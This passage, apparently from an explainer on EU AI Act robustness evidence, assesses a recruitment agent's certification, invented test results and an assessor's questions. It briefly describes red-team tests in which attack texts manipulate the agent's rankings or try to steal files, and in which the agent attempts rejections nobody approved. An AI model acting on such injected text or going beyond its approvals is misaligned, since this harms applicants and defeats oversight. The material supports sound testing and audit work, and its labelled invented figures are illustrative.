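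It is also unknown whether certified agents have fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 was too new for a controlled comparison. He compared it to multi-factor authentication, where specific controls that auditors could check reduced breaches more than general policies did. The comparison is plausible, but it isn't evidence about agents, and Koyejo co-founded an AI security company. The benefits he says early adopters report are mostly commercial, such as faster purchasing decisions.

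A certificate may still be worth having for a recruitment agent, because the law doesn't require anyone outside the provider to examine the agent before release. An outside tester may find an entry point that the provider's staff overlooked. The provider can list the standard under point 7 of Annex IV and include the test report under point 2(g). The report is more valuable than the certificate, which on its own shows only that the provider passed an assessment. An authority can weigh the report like any other test if it specifies the agent's version, the attacker's knowledge and the number of attempts.

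### The evidence on one page

The following summary uses invented results for version 4.2 of the recruitment agent. The provider signed the limits on 1 April 2027 and finished testing on 28 May. The tests used the released configuration, except that when testers counted attempts, the layer recorded forbidden calls without blocking them.

| Requirement | Limit | Result | Main weakness of the evidence |
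|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rankings: 15(1), 15(3) | On average, 8 of the recruiters' top 10 are in the agent's top 20 | 8.4, on 60 past vacancies | Recruiters often disagree with each other |
| Consistency: 15(1) | pass^8 of at least 70%, within the boundary | 76%, on 50 tasks | The provider wrote the tasks |
| Unapproved rejections: 9, 15(4) | Attempts in at most 0.1% of runs; none sent | No attempts in 3,000 runs; upper bound 0.1% | The bound assumes independent runs |
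| Failed approval service: 15(4) | The layer holds every email | 60 of 60 held | Only three kinds of failure |
| Theft of files: 15(5) | No success in 400 revised attempts | None | Two testers, five days |
| Manipulated rankings: 15(5) | Upper bound of 1% | Version 4.1 failed, with 7 successes in 300; version 4.2 had none in 300 new texts | No rule can block a new attack that works |
| Detection and recovery: 15(5) | Staff find and reverse 9 of 10 planted attacks within a day | 9 of 10 | Staff knew that a drill was due that month |
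| Legitimate replies blocked: 15(1) | At most 1% | 12 of 2,000, or 0.6% | Few applicants with unusual names |

Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, sorts evidence for Article 15 into two groups in its page on the article. Some items need only a yes or no, such as whether a robustness report exists. Others need judgement, such as whether the accuracy limits suit the intended use. The summary answers the yes-or-no questions quickly, so a sceptical assessor would concentrate on the others:

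- Who chose the 1% limit for manipulated rankings, and which test results had they already seen?
- How many versions failed before 4.2 passed, and are their reports in the file?
- How many families do the 300 attack texts come from? If there are only 30, the upper bound could be close to 10%.
- Did the same attacks work with the defences switched off?
- What happened to the runs that crashed?
- Does the mail server's log contain any email that the enforcement layer's log doesn't?
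- Can an employer widen the agent's permissions without the provider noticing?
- How often is the approver really away, and what has the agent done on those days since release?
- Do wrong rankings and blocked replies affect some groups of applicants more than others?
- Which changes since version 4.2 did the provider decide were not substantial, and who made that decision?
- If the supplier withdrew this model tomorrow, which of these results would still hold?
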